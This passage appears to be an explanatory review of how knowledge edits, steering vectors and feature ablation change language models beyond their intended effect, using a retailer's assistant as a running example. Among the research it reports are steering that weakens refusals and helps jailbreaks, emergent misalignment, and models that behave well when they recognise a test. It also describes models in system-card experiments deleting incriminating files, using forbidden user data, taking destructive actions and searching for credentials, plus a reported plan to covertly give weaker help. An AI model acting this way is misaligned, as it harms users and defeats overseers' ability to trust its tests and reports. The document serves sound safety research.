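Researchers usually measure three things in an edited model. Success, or reliability, is the share of edited prompts that now get the new answer. Generalisation is the same share for paraphrases of those prompts. Locality is the share of unrelated prompts on which the edited model still gives the baseline model's answer. Some studies also measure portability, which is whether the model gets the consequences of the new fact right.

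Locality is a regression test whose result depends heavily on which unrelated prompts the tester picks. Meng and colleagues show this with two datasets. The older one, zsRE, draws its unrelated questions from a huge pool of possible facts. GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% of them correctly before any edit, 24.2% after a ROME edit and 23.2% after ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, so the methods looked about equally safe. Their own dataset, CounterFact, asks about neighbours of the edited subject. If the edit changes the Space Needle's location, for example, the test asks about other things in Seattle. On those questions the unedited model scored 78.1%, ROME 75.4% and ordinary fine-tuning 40.4%. Both methods made the intended edit 100% of the time, but fine-tuning also changed many of the answers about neighbours.

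Fifteen volunteers compared texts from edited models and found ROME's somewhat less fluent than those from a more cautious kind of fine-tuning. Even the better dataset's automatic measures had not detected this loss.

A locality test covers only facts. It includes no arithmetic, harmful requests or conflicting documents, all of which may matter more to a retailer than whether its assistant still recalls facts such as the location of the Space Needle.

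### One edit under realistic conditions

For some years, researchers reported success rates close to 100% for editing methods. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that much of this success came from two testing practices. Testers used teacher forcing, which means they fed the model the correct answer so far at each step, so an early mistake couldn't lead to later ones. They also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. When Yang and colleagues let the edited models write until they stopped on their own, some gave the correct answer and then kept repeating it. One model, asked when April Fools' Day ends, gave the intended answer, April 1st, but then added that April 1st "ends at noon on April 2nd".

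In one study, researchers tested six editing methods on questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had previously got wrong. On average, the edited model answered 38.5% of them correctly, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. The edited model also rambled, a side effect that the usual success test had hidden.

For unrelated facts, however, their results support light re-testing. When they made one edit at a time, each on a fresh copy of the model, locality stayed consistently good. A retailer that corrects one fact with a well-tested method probably doesn't need to worry much about the model's other facts, except those closely related to the corrected one.

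In models that write out their reasoning before answering, an edit can also fail partway through the response. He, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, to give "Dagobert" as the father of the mythical Eteocles. The edited model began with Dagobert, continued with "Wait, no", and ended with Clovis I, which was neither the old answer nor the new one. A test that checked only the first word would have recorded a success.

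### Edits that accumulate

Most developers make more than one correction, so Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in a row on each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Average locality fell to 21.3%. That average overstates the locality of weight edits because it includes GRACE, a method that stores its edits outside the original weights. GRACE scored 100% on locality but gave the new answer only about 2% of the time. Without GRACE, average locality was about 4%.

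They also tracked whether earlier corrections lasted as they added new ones. Using MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads each update over several layers, they edited Llama-3-8B in five batches of 20 facts. The first batch worked well initially but lost much of its effect as later batches overwrote it. MEMIT worked best when they made all the edits in one batch.

How soon the damage appears depends on the method. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) reports that ROME's locality fell to zero within 25 successive edits on both GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. MEMIT kept a perfect locality score on GPT-J at every point the study recorded. The published version attributes the damage to ROME specifically, withdrawing an earlier draft's claim that weight editing in general was the cause.

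He and colleagues tested a reasoning model's mathematical ability as well as its recall of facts. Before any edits, the model averaged 53.47% on five sets of mathematics problems. After 10 ROME edits it scored 50.73%, a drop a reviewer might accept, but after 100 it scored zero. With 100 AlphaEdit edits instead, it scored 53.12%. However, 100 successive AlphaEdit edits cut its correct answers to unrelated factual questions from 15.5% to 8%, a loss that a developer who re-tested only mathematics would have missed.

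In *Latent Knowledge Scalpel*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) made many edits at once instead of in sequence. The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B. Locality here covers questions about the edited subject whose answers the edit should not have changed, such as a person's birthplace after an edit to their occupation.

| Method | Success after 100 / 1,000 / 10,000 edits | Locality after 100 / 1,000 / 10,000 edits |
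|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 93.2% / 78.7% / 38.1% | 30.0% / 27.2% / 17.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 97.6% / 94.0% / 12.1% | 64.9% / 35.0% / 2.0% |
| WISE, which puts edits in a side memory | 82.5% / 69.1% / 44.8% | 99.0% / 92.5% / 73.9% |
| Latent Knowledge Scalpel (LKS) | 100% / 100% / 97.9% | 78.0% / 78.8% / 73.7% |

AlphaEdit's success rate barely changed between 100 and 1,000 edits and then collapsed, so a good result at one number of edits is weak evidence of how a method will perform at ten times as many. Liu and colleagues also tested mathematics, sentiment analysis and simple logical inference. After thousands of edits, MEMIT and AlphaEdit had substantially damaged all three abilities, while LKS preserved them almost fully even at 10,000.

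LKS, however, leaves the model's weights unchanged. It checks whether a prompt mentions a subject on its list. If so, a small separate network replaces the activations for that subject in one layer. If not, the baseline model runs as usual. This is closer to conditional steering than to weight editing, so its good results don't show that anyone can safely rewrite thousands of facts in the weights.

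Two other studies offer better evidence that this may be possible. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, found that a model's general abilities depend closely on the strongest directions in its weight matrices, and that repeated edits gradually disrupt those directions. Their method, REVIVE, protects them and substantially preserved general abilities through up to 20,000 successive edits. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) instead trained models on stories that contain the new facts and on questions that require reasoning about them. The edited models' MMLU scores did not fall, and when the edits came in five batches, later batches did only modest harm to earlier ones.

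### Is the damage unavoidable?

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, are more pessimistic. They argue that the weakness lies in how models represent information, so that any small change to the weights can have disproportionate effects. A model's activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. Ren and colleagues compare the shift that an edit causes along each direction with the usual size of the activations there:

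R = √n |c| / σ

Here c is the shift along the direction, n is the number of sample inputs, and σ/√n is the typical size of the activations along it. If an edit adds 0.1 along two directions, and activations are typically around 10 along the first and 0.01 along the second, then R is 0.01 for the first, a 1% disturbance, and 10 for the second, where the shift is ten times the size of a typical activation. In layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B, activations along the strongest direction are about 75 million times as large as those along the weakest. Ren and colleagues report that a single edit often pushes R above 1 in many directions.

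The formula explains how a small edit could cause large distortions, but it doesn't show that those distortions matter. The paper states that it doesn't assume the weak directions carry meaning. If the later layers ignore a direction, an edit could multiply the activity along it tenfold without changing the output. REVIVE also seems to be evidence against a purely pessimistic reading, since protecting the strongest directions in the weights was enough to prevent much of the harm.

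This group and He and colleagues, who have several members in common, both recommend a simpler way to update facts, which is to keep the new information in a text file, retrieve the relevant passage and put it in the prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues got 84.4% success this way, against 69.49% for AlphaEdit. Correct answers to unrelated questions rose slightly, from 14.26% to 16.03%, whereas AlphaEdit reduced them to 8.38%. A retailer whose refund terms have changed can do the same and leave the validated weights unchanged. This is less useful for changing tone, where prompting may already have failed.

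### When the benchmark stays the same

An assistant that looks things up has to decide which document to rely on when documents disagree. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) tested how edits affect this ability. Anand made 1,000 successive factual edits to Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, then asked it about 174 facts that the edits did not target. For each fact, Anand gave the model a passage and compared the log probability of the passage's answer with that of the answer the model had originally given from memory.

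In the unedited model, this margin varied widely from case to case. After 1,000 edits with a cautiously tuned LoRA adapter, its spread had shrunk by 36%, so the model distinguished less between cases where it should rely on the passage and cases where it shouldn't. The error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2% among the quarter of decisions with the largest margins, whose answers a company would be most inclined to send out without a human check.

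Anand then ran a more practical test that paired each question with three documents: one correct, one outdated and one deliberately misleading. A shop that leaves last year's refund policy on its server creates a milder version of this problem.

| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | Perplexity (lower is better) | Accuracy with conflicting documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 62.75% | 9.80 | 59.2% |
| Cautious LoRA, 1,000 edits | 62.75% | 28.96 | 47.1% |
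| MEMIT, 1,000 edits | 60.50% | 11.49 | 45.4% |
| AlphaEdit, 1,000 edits | 27.50% | 30.70 | 2.9% |

The cautious adapter didn't change the model's MMLU score, but it lowered its score on conflicting documents by 12 points. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, almost tripled, so checking it would have revealed a problem with the adapter. That check would have helped much less with MEMIT, which raised perplexity by only 17%. The size of the weight change doesn't explain the loss. When Anand added random noise of a matching size to the same layers, the model's judgement of documents hardly changed.

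Three of Anand's five combinations of model and method fell to roughly 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions. Edit success remained at 100% in all three, and locality looked normal. Anand and colleagues had seen the reverse with AlphaEdit, where mathematics held up but unrelated facts suffered. A good score on either locality or general ability therefore can't replace a test of the other.

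Anand used the cautious adapter to apply the same 1,000 edits to a second model, Mistral-7B, in three different orders, and the harm to the model's judgement of documents varied more than threefold. The finished model therefore needs its own test, even if a reviewer has approved every edit. Anand also examined the separate parts of the MEMIT update on Qwen, which changes five matrices. Applying the change to any one matrix had almost no effect, but applying all five together reduced the spread of the margin by 38%, so testing the parts separately would have missed this reduction.

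### When safety behaviour changes

*Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (Banerjee, 2025), a doctoral thesis, provides the clearest case of safety changing while benchmark scores stay stable. It compares Llama-2-7B before and after editing. The unedited model scored 45.15% on MMLU. Two edited versions, the ones with the most and the fewest harmful answers on one of the thesis's tests, scored 44.73% and 44.88%. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, the unedited model scored 78.6% and the edited ones 77.9% and 78.2%. The largest change was a 2.5-point drop for one version on one of the two scoring methods for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

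Harmful output changed much more. Banerjee used GPT-4 to judge whether answers to dangerous questions on seven topics were harmful, and its verdicts matched those of human judges in 97.5% of the cases the humans checked. After editing, the share of harmful plain-text answers rose on six topics, by up to 15.8 percentage points, and fell by 4.3 points on the seventh.

*How (un)ethical are instruction-centric responses of LLMs?* (2024) first reported these results, which concern a model that is now old. The edits were also deliberately harmful, so they are weak evidence about what a well-meant edit would do. But MMLU would have been useless for telling the edited versions apart, since the versions with the most and the fewest harmful answers differed by 0.15 points.

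There is some evidence that less hostile editing can make a model less safe. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) reports that even a few dozen edits can lower Llama-2-7B's scores on tests of truthfulness and toxic language. The decline was not steady, and at 100 edits scores improved with many of the editing methods. A developer therefore can't assume that a clean result at one stage will hold at the next.

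### Narrow training with broad effects

Training the retailer's adapters on examples of flattering and plain answers would carry a different risk. In 2025 researchers described emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in areas the training did not cover. In a common example, a model trained to write insecure code may also start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

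Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the resulting misalignment as broad "yet uneven". It shows up much more on some questions than on others, so a short list of test questions could easily miss it. They also found moderate to high similarity between how the training shifted the model's activations on the training prompts and how it shifted them on unrelated test prompts. This is reminiscent of ROME's spillover, in which other subjects receive a scaled copy of the shift meant for one subject.

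*An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a study of how robust the effect is, describes a 2025 set-up that produces it with a single rank-one adapter, which has the same form as a ROME edit. The adapter has few parameters, but the set-up multiplies its contribution by 256, so other rank-one adapters may not carry the same risk.

Larger changes don't always have broader effects. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code in two ways, from the same starting weights. Training a rank-32 LoRA adapter produced broad misalignment, but full fine-tuning, which can change every weight in the model, did not.

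The paper looked for an explanation in the model's activations, where it had identified a direction associated with misaligned behaviour. It measured how closely each kind of training moved the model along that direction, on a scale from −1 (directly away) to 1 (directly towards). A rank-one adapter scored +0.17 and full fine-tuning scored −0.10. A second method of finding the direction gave full fine-tuning a positive score, but the adapters still moved the model further towards misalignment.

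This result covers one model and one kind of training data, and it is an exception, since full fine-tuning usually produces emergent misalignment too. Still, a rule that based the amount of re-testing on the number of weights changed would have required less testing for the adapter, the version that became misaligned.

None of this implies that training an assistant to pay fewer compliments will make it malicious. The published cases of emergent misalignment start from bad examples, such as insecure code, while the retailer's examples of plain answers are harmless. Subtracting the flattering adapter is more worrying. It should push the model away from whatever the adapter's training taught, but nobody can tell from the algebra alone what that included besides flattery. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* checked for side effects only with narrow multiple-choice questions, so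 it doesn't show whether the edited assistant would still refuse a fraudulent request or pick the current refund policy over last year's.

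## What else changes when a model is steered or a feature is removed?

A ROME edit affects another subject only to the extent that the subject's key resembles the edited one. Constant steering has no such limit, so its side effects can appear in any kind of answer. Ablating a learned feature is more selective, but the developer usually has only an automatically generated label to indicate what the feature does.

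Researchers have tended to check steered models on a few hand-picked measures. But in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered about 50 behaviours one at a time and measured the effects on 67 behaviours.

### Steering one behaviour and measuring the rest

Ong and colleagues used three open models: Google's Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Their behaviours include showing empathy, using analogies, adding security checks to code, and noticing harmful intent behind a request. For each one they computed a difference-of-means vector from about 50 pairs of prompts, and added it at one layer near the middle of the model, at every token. They kept a vector only if it moved its own behaviour in the intended direction. They then measured the side effects in four steps:

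1. For each vector, they found the widest range of strengths, negative and positive, at which the model still wrote coherent text.
2. They ran the model at five evenly spaced strengths across that range, four times on each of 96 prompts. The prompts came in six sets, among them ambiguous requests ("Book me a flight."), messages from upset customers and borderline-harmful questions, so that each behaviour had an opportunity to appear.
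3. A separate model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.
4. For each pair of behaviours, they fitted a straight line relating the score to the strength, and multiplied its slope by the width of the range.

Suppose a vector for brevity has a range from −2 to 2, and the average score for giving examples falls steadily from 2.8 at −2 to 2.0 at 2. The side effect is the slope (−0.2) times the width of the range (4), which is −0.8. The unsteered model scores 2.4, so a developer who applies the vector at 2 sees a drop of only 0.4, half the size of the side effect. The same applies to all the effect sizes in the study, because they compare strong suppression with strong amplification.

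| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours steered | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Pairs with a significant side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Side effects per steered behaviour | about 22 | about 32 | about 33 |
| Median size of a significant side effect | 0.20 points | 0.25 points | 0.25 points |
| Significant side effects above half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |

With thousands of comparisons per model, some differences will look significant by chance. Ong and colleagues corrected for this, aiming to keep false positives to no more than about 5% of the effects they flagged. On Gemma-3-4B, that would be roughly 56 of 1,124 flagged effects, far too few to change the overall result. Steering along random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. That control was small, but it suggests that the side effects come from the particular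 directions people choose, and that a model can tolerate a good deal of random disturbance.

Most of the effects are modest. For a developer who steers in only one direction from the unsteered model, halving the median gives a shift of 0.10 to 0.13 points, which nobody would notice in a single answer. The number of side effects varies a lot. On Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative (offering unrequested suggestions) changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed nine. The smallest model had the fewest side effects, but the usable steering strengths differed so much between models that Ong and colleagues compare effect sizes only within a model. The table therefore doesn't show whether larger models are more easily disturbed.

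### Mostly style, with exceptions

One pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in these effects on all three models. It ranges from short, punchy answers to ones that show more initiative, give more examples and build up an explanation in stages. A vector meant for something else often also shifts the model along this range. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clearer explanations of policy raised initiative by 1.09 points and lowered the punchiness of advertising copy by 0.89. Steering towards minimal answers lowered example-giving by 0.92.

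A retailer could easily run into side effects like these. If it steers the assistant to explain more clearly why a customer can't have a refund, the assistant may also start offering unrequested advice. Subtracting the flattery vector might also make the assistant terser, since compliments take up words, and it may then stop telling customers what to do next or whom to contact. Neither change would be dangerous, and the retailer would probably spot either one by comparing a few hundred old and new answers.

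Answer length alone doesn't explain the pattern. Ong and colleagues found that it accounts for at most 19% of the measured effects, and the pattern remained when they removed the judge's ordinary response to longer answers. Overlapping definitions of the 67 behaviours don't seem to explain it either, because the strongest pattern in the scores of unsteered answers explained only 9% to 10% of the variance in those scores.

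The 64% figure can mislead, though, because variance weights large effects much more heavily than small ones. Counted individually, 43% to 50% of the significant side effects come more from something else than from the main pattern. When Ong and colleagues subtracted the pattern, at least 80% of the side effects still went in the same direction as before. A developer who monitors only answer length would miss a large share of the side effects.

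This matters most for safety. On four core safety behaviours, the style pattern accounted for 41% of the effect on Gemma-3-4B, 43% on Gemma-3-12B and 60% on Qwen2.5-7B. On the two Gemma models, safety shifted mostly for reasons unrelated to how much the model elaborates, so a steered model could sound exactly right and still handle risky questions differently.

Side effects aren't always symmetric, either. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs in which each behaviour significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this. This is a problem for any check that relies on how similar two vectors are, because similarity is the same in both directions. A team that has measured how steering towards brevity affects caution still doesn't know the reverse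 effect.

These numbers are fairly repeatable. The effects ranked similarly when measured on two separate halves of the prompts, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.86, and a second judge, from the Qwen family, agreed closely with the first on the answers it re-scored. The judge's agreement with people is much less certain. One of the researchers rated 20 test answers for each of 15 behaviours, starting from ratings drafted by a language model, and the judge met the study's standard of agreement on only four behaviours. Agreement was almost perfect for two of these, detection of harmful intent and empathy. For the other 11, the judge may be measuring something slightly different from what its instructions describe.

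The settings are also stronger than many developers would choose. Ong and colleagues steered as strongly as they could before the text degenerated, and later found that their settings for three behaviours on Gemma-3-4B were 2.5 times too strong. A retailer that needs only mild steering should see smaller effects. None of the prompts came from someone working hard to break the model's safeguards, so the results don't show how well a steered model resists such attempts.

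### Weaker refusals from harmless examples

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, studied what else changes when a developer steers a model with good intentions. They built two steering vectors from harmless data. The first was meant to make a model refuse fewer harmless requests, and came from 100 ordinary instructions, each paired with a short refusal and a short agreement. The second was meant to make a model answer in JSON, a structured format that other software can read, and came from prompts with and without a request for JSON.

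The JSON vector needs a formula of its own, because Xiong and colleagues adjusted its strength to each state:

h′ = h + (z − h·u)u

Here u is the unit vector for the JSON direction, and z is the average amount of u in the model's states when a prompt asks for JSON. The edit sets the amount of u to z on every input. If z were 0, this would be ordinary ablation.

Both vectors had the intended effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it. On Gemma, for example, refusals of harmless requests fell from 18% to 1%, and valid JSON output rose from 69% to 81%. A company that tested only for the intended improvement would have judged either edit a success.

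Xiong and colleagues then sent the models 400 plainly harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and used a classifier to label which answers were harmful. Steering with the compliance vector raised the share of harmful answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 2% to 38.5%. The JSON vector raised the share from Llama-2-7B-Chat from 0% to 11.5%.

The first result is large but not very surprising, since the developer asked for fewer refusals and got fewer, even for requests the model should have refused. The JSON result is smaller but more worrying, because a preference for JSON seems unrelated to safety. A reviewer who sorted edits into "safety-related" and "other" would have put this edit under "other".

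Steering also made the models easier to manipulate. One automated attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded for 77% of the harmful requests without steering, 95% with the compliance vector, and about 89% with the JSON vector. Two other attacks also succeeded more often with steering, but they were tested on only 50 requests. One of the JSON increases in those tests, from 10% to 14%, was a difference of two requests and could easily be due to chance.

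Xiong and colleagues propose an explanation that fits the algebra of constant steering. Suppose a model refuses a request when the dot product of its state with some "harmfulness" direction w is above zero. Adding a steering vector v with strength α to every state changes that score by α(w·v), whatever the request. If the change is −2, a request that scored 1.5 now scores −0.5 and gets an answer, while one that scored 4 is still refused. Even if v doesn't resemble a refusal vector, a slight overlap with w is enough to cause this when the steering is strong.

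Some evidence supports this account. On harmful requests, steering changed the model's predictions most at the first few tokens, where a model typically starts to either refuse or help. In a two-dimensional plot of the activations, each vector moved about 60% of the harmful prompts to the harmless side, but such plots distort distances, so they deserve less weight than the counts of harmful answers.

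These three models date from 2023 and 2024, and safety training has changed since. Still, the effect was large enough to cast doubt on the assumption that harmless data makes a harmless vector. Xiong and colleagues had some early success with adding harmful prompts to the data used to build the vector, which helped the steered model keep more of its resistance. They recommend testing the steered configuration before release, and again whenever the vector, layer or strength changes.

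Steering can apparently also reproduce emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a vector, built from a narrow task, that made models misbehave broadly. The harmful answers were more coherent and easier to act on than those from fine-tuned models, and the severity varied substantially between models. So choosing steering over a small adapter doesn't remove this risk.

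### Switching off one feature

Removing a single learned feature sounds more surgical than pushing every state in the same direction. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each state x as a sum, which Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, write in this form:

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is the direction of one feature, and each a is that feature's activity on the current input. The vector b is constant, and ε is the reconstruction error, the part of the state that the autoencoder doesn't capture. We ablate feature 1 by setting a₁ to zero.

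For example, a state might have two entries and two active features, with no constant. If the first feature has direction (1, 0) and activity 2, the second has direction (0.6, 0.8) and activity 1, and the error is (0.1, −0.2), the state is (2.7, 0.6). Switching off the first feature leaves (0.7, 0.6). Ablating its direction would leave (0, 0.6), which also deletes the first entry of the second feature's contribution. Switching off a feature therefore disturbs other features less than ablating its direction does, but it leaves some of that direction in the state.

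The autoencoder's error can also change the model. If the software passes on only what the autoencoder captured, the state becomes (2.6, 0.8) before anyone switches off a feature. Bohacek and colleagues avoided this by adding the error back. A developer who doesn't add it back has made two edits, changing the feature and inserting the autoencoder, and should test the model with the autoencoder running and every feature left on.

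All this assumes that the feature corresponds to one idea. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examined that assumption on Llama 3.1 8B, the model whose sycophancy features Bohacek and colleagues switched off. The study used public autoencoders with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. Some features matched their automatic labels. A layer 18 feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and strengthening it changed the model's answer about its favourite drink from a margarita to coffee.

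Other labels were wrong. A feature in layer 29 labeled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about lowering something at a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". Another feature had a label about exposure to hazards, but responded to the word "exposure" in any sense. With that feature suppressed, the model no longer included wearing protective glasses in its advice on chemical experiments. In a passage on photography, it wrote that both faster and slower shutter speeds make a picture blurry.

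Those examples come from single prompts and from edits much stronger than ablation. Ronge and colleagues multiplied a feature's activity by one plus a coefficient, so a coefficient of −1 ablates the feature by setting its activity to zero. They used −10 for "exposure" and −20 for "coff", which multiply the activity by −9 and −19. Ablation would be milder, but it would act on the same inputs, and a retailer reading the label wouldn't know that a "coffee" feature was also related to coffins.

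Some features are active nearly all the time. One in layer 15, labeled as related to climate change, was active on more than 96% of tokens. Switching it off would alter the model's state at almost every word, so the edit would lose most of the selectivity that made ablation attractive. The company can easily check for this beforehand by counting how often the feature is active in its own conversations.

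Duplication causes the opposite problem, because switching off one feature may leave the behaviour in place if others carry the same information. Ronge and colleagues found five features about coffee in layer 18 alone and more than 150 across the model. Later parts of the network may also compensate by drawing on a different feature. Either way, a test could show almost no effect, and the developer might conclude that the feature was unimportant and safe to remove. If a later edit removes the substitute, the two edits together could have a much larger effect than either would alone, as with the five matrices in Anand's experiment, which had a large effect only in combination.

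### How much ability is lost?

Few solid measurements exist of how much capability a model loses after feature edits. Ronge and colleagues cite one from 2024, in which Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic steered 29 features and re-ran MMLU. Scores hardly changed over a moderate range of steering strengths, though they were highest with no steering. This is somewhat reassuring, but Ronge and colleagues point out that the scores may have held up because the features had little influence on the model. A fair test would report the intended effect and the capability loss at the same steering strength. MMLU scores also didn't reflect the damage that a cautious adapter did to a model's handling of conflicting documents, so a steady score is weak evidence that a shop assistant still works properly.

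*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports a more favourable result from using feature steering to repair models that fine-tuning had made misaligned. Strengthening one safety-related feature in a Llama model cut the share of misaligned answers from 22.92% to 1.67%, and steering a different feature in a Gemma 2 model cut it from 27.50% to 1.25%. In most cases, a feature that worked for a model misaligned by one kind of data, such as medical text, also worked for models misaligned by other kinds.

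Suppressing the features that had most strongly induced misalignment was less dependable. It worked well in some models, but in Qwen and Gemma 2 suppressing the top features failed to repair the model across the different kinds of data. Neither approach reduced how often the models gave incoherent answers. The edits seem to have been specific, which should limit side effects but also means that one repair is unlikely to fix every problem.

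Someone can correct a fault in a model without understanding what caused it. Labarta and colleagues asked eight machine-learning researchers and engineers to debug CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In one task, words written on an image led the model to misclassify it; in the other, changing a person's apparent gender changed the job the model assigned. All eight corrected both faults by turning features up or down, including some who had not worked out which feature was responsible. A feature for "woman" ranked among the strongest influences in both tasks, so someone who suppressed it to fix the gender bias would also have changed how the model handled written words. Participants worried about such side effects, and about whether a correction found on one image would hold for others.

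### When a developer suppresses the recognition of tests

The language models discussed so far are all small by current standards. For large commercial models, the best public evidence comes from system cards, the reports developers publish about testing a new model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes suppressing internal features to see whether the safety results would change.

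Claude Sonnet 4.5 often said that it seemed to be in a test, so its good behavior might have depended on knowing it was being checked. To investigate, Anthropic picked 14 vectors that might represent this awareness and steered the model away from each in turn. Ten were autoencoder features, with labels such as "Fantasy / fiction" and "Fake or suspicious content". The other four were differences between paired prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and another announcing a real one.

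The main test had 100 scenarios that tempt a model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in more than 80% of them and misbehaved in none. Steering away from any of the 14 vectors made such remarks less common. For some vectors, it also caused misbehaviour, mostly in 5% or fewer of the scenarios and at most in 8% to 9%. Suppressing ten random features at the same strength caused no misbehaviour.

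A result of zero in 100 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so the smallest increases may not mean much. The largest are harder to dismiss, especially because random features produced no comparable increase. Anthropic chose the steering strengths by trial and error and excluded garbled answers. It also acknowledges that steering may simply have damaged the model's reasoning in one case, where the model deleted incriminating files without visible deliberation.

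Results on other tests changed less. On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, misbehaviour rose from zero to one or a few cases. On a test about financial crime, it stayed at zero with every vector. Even at its worst, the steered model misbehaved no more often on the main test than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which did so in about 11% of the same scenarios. Anthropic also tried the vectors on an earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found larger increases in misbehaviour. An edit tested on one version of a model may therefore have different effects on the next, even if customers would regard the two versions as one model.

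Nobody proposed to deploy these edits, but a retailer might well want to suppress a feature like "Fake or suspicious content" if its assistant kept treating genuine customers as scammers. In a separate set of simulated conversations, suppressing that feature increased several kinds of concerning behaviour at once, as did suppressing one other vector. In one conversation, the edited model trained a system on user data that it had just acknowledged it was not allowed to use.

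Before-and-after comparisons can also mislead if a model behaves well partly because it recognises tests, since an edit can change its results by changing how often it recognises them. An edit that made the model more likely to identify artificial scenarios as tests could improve every safety score without making the model any safer in service. A regression test can't distinguish this effect from a real safety improvement unless the tester also measures how often each version recognises that it is being tested.

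Anthropic has repeated the experiment on later models. In the version reported in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used three vectors, for awareness of tests, sensitivity to monitoring and behaving differently when observed. As controls, it used vectors from pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as a train arriving and a train leaving. Suppressing the three vectors moderately increased misaligned behaviour in simulated conversations. Cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model increased most, while deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. The experiment used an early version of the model, and an automated judge scored the conversations.

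### Calm vectors and destructive actions

The same system card contains a result that matters more for everyday edits to tone. Anthropic collected internal coding sessions in which an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. Anthropic cut each session off just before the destructive step, steered the model, and let it continue.

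Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, while steering towards frustration, paranoia, "perfectionist", "cautious" or "analytical" made them less common. This seems to be because the calmer model less often stopped to think before it acted. Anthropic had not expected this result, and most developers might reasonably assume that a calmer assistant is safer.

A relaxed manner may do no harm in an assistant that only answers questions. If the retailer also lets it cancel orders or issue refunds, an edit to its manner could change how it uses those powers, and tests of its wording would not reveal the change. The sessions were chosen because they had already gone wrong once, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often a calm assistant would cause damage in ordinary use.

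The effects of steering also don't always grow steadily with strength. In one session, the model had been searching for login credentials it wasn't supposed to have. Steering away from a feature for "unsafe and risky code" reduced the searching, because the model tried to do the task by ordinary means. Moderate steering towards the feature also reduced it, because the model flagged the task as unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate steering increased the bad behaviour and stronger steering brought it back down.

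Ong and colleagues summarised each side effect with a straight line, which fit reasonably well for most of their prompts. But the line failed a statistical test for 12% to 23% of the groups of answers they checked, depending on the model, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The curvature was usually slight, though Anthropic's examples show that it can occasionally be severe enough to reverse the conclusion.

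Commercial developers have begun to consider steering deployed models. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 would, in a narrow set of cases, respond less effectively to requests for help with developing frontier AI models, without telling the user. Anthropic named steering vectors among the possible methods, then reversed the decision within 48 hours after strong criticism. Such a safeguard has to switch on for the right requests and at the right strength, and test results at one strength are a poor guide to behavior at another. If the retailer has tested its flattery vector at α = −2 and later decides that −1 is enough, the weaker setting will probably be safer, but the retailer would need to rerun the tests to confirm it.

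## Can side effects be predicted without testing the edited model?

Ong and colleagues generated about 128,000 answers per model to measure how steering each behaviour affected the others. Few companies could repeat that for every edit. Researchers have tried several ways to recognise a minor edit with less effort. If one worked, the retailer could skip most of the testing.

### The size of the change

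The number of altered weights is easy to count, but it depends on how the developer makes the edit. The same ablation can change many stored weights or none. The count can also be a poor guide to an edit's intended effect. *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics* (2026) describes small weight edits that repair a flaw in a physics model. With the unrepaired model's unwanted response set to 1, an edit of 142 parameters reduced it to 0.06, and an edit of 10,122 parameters reduced it to 0.05.

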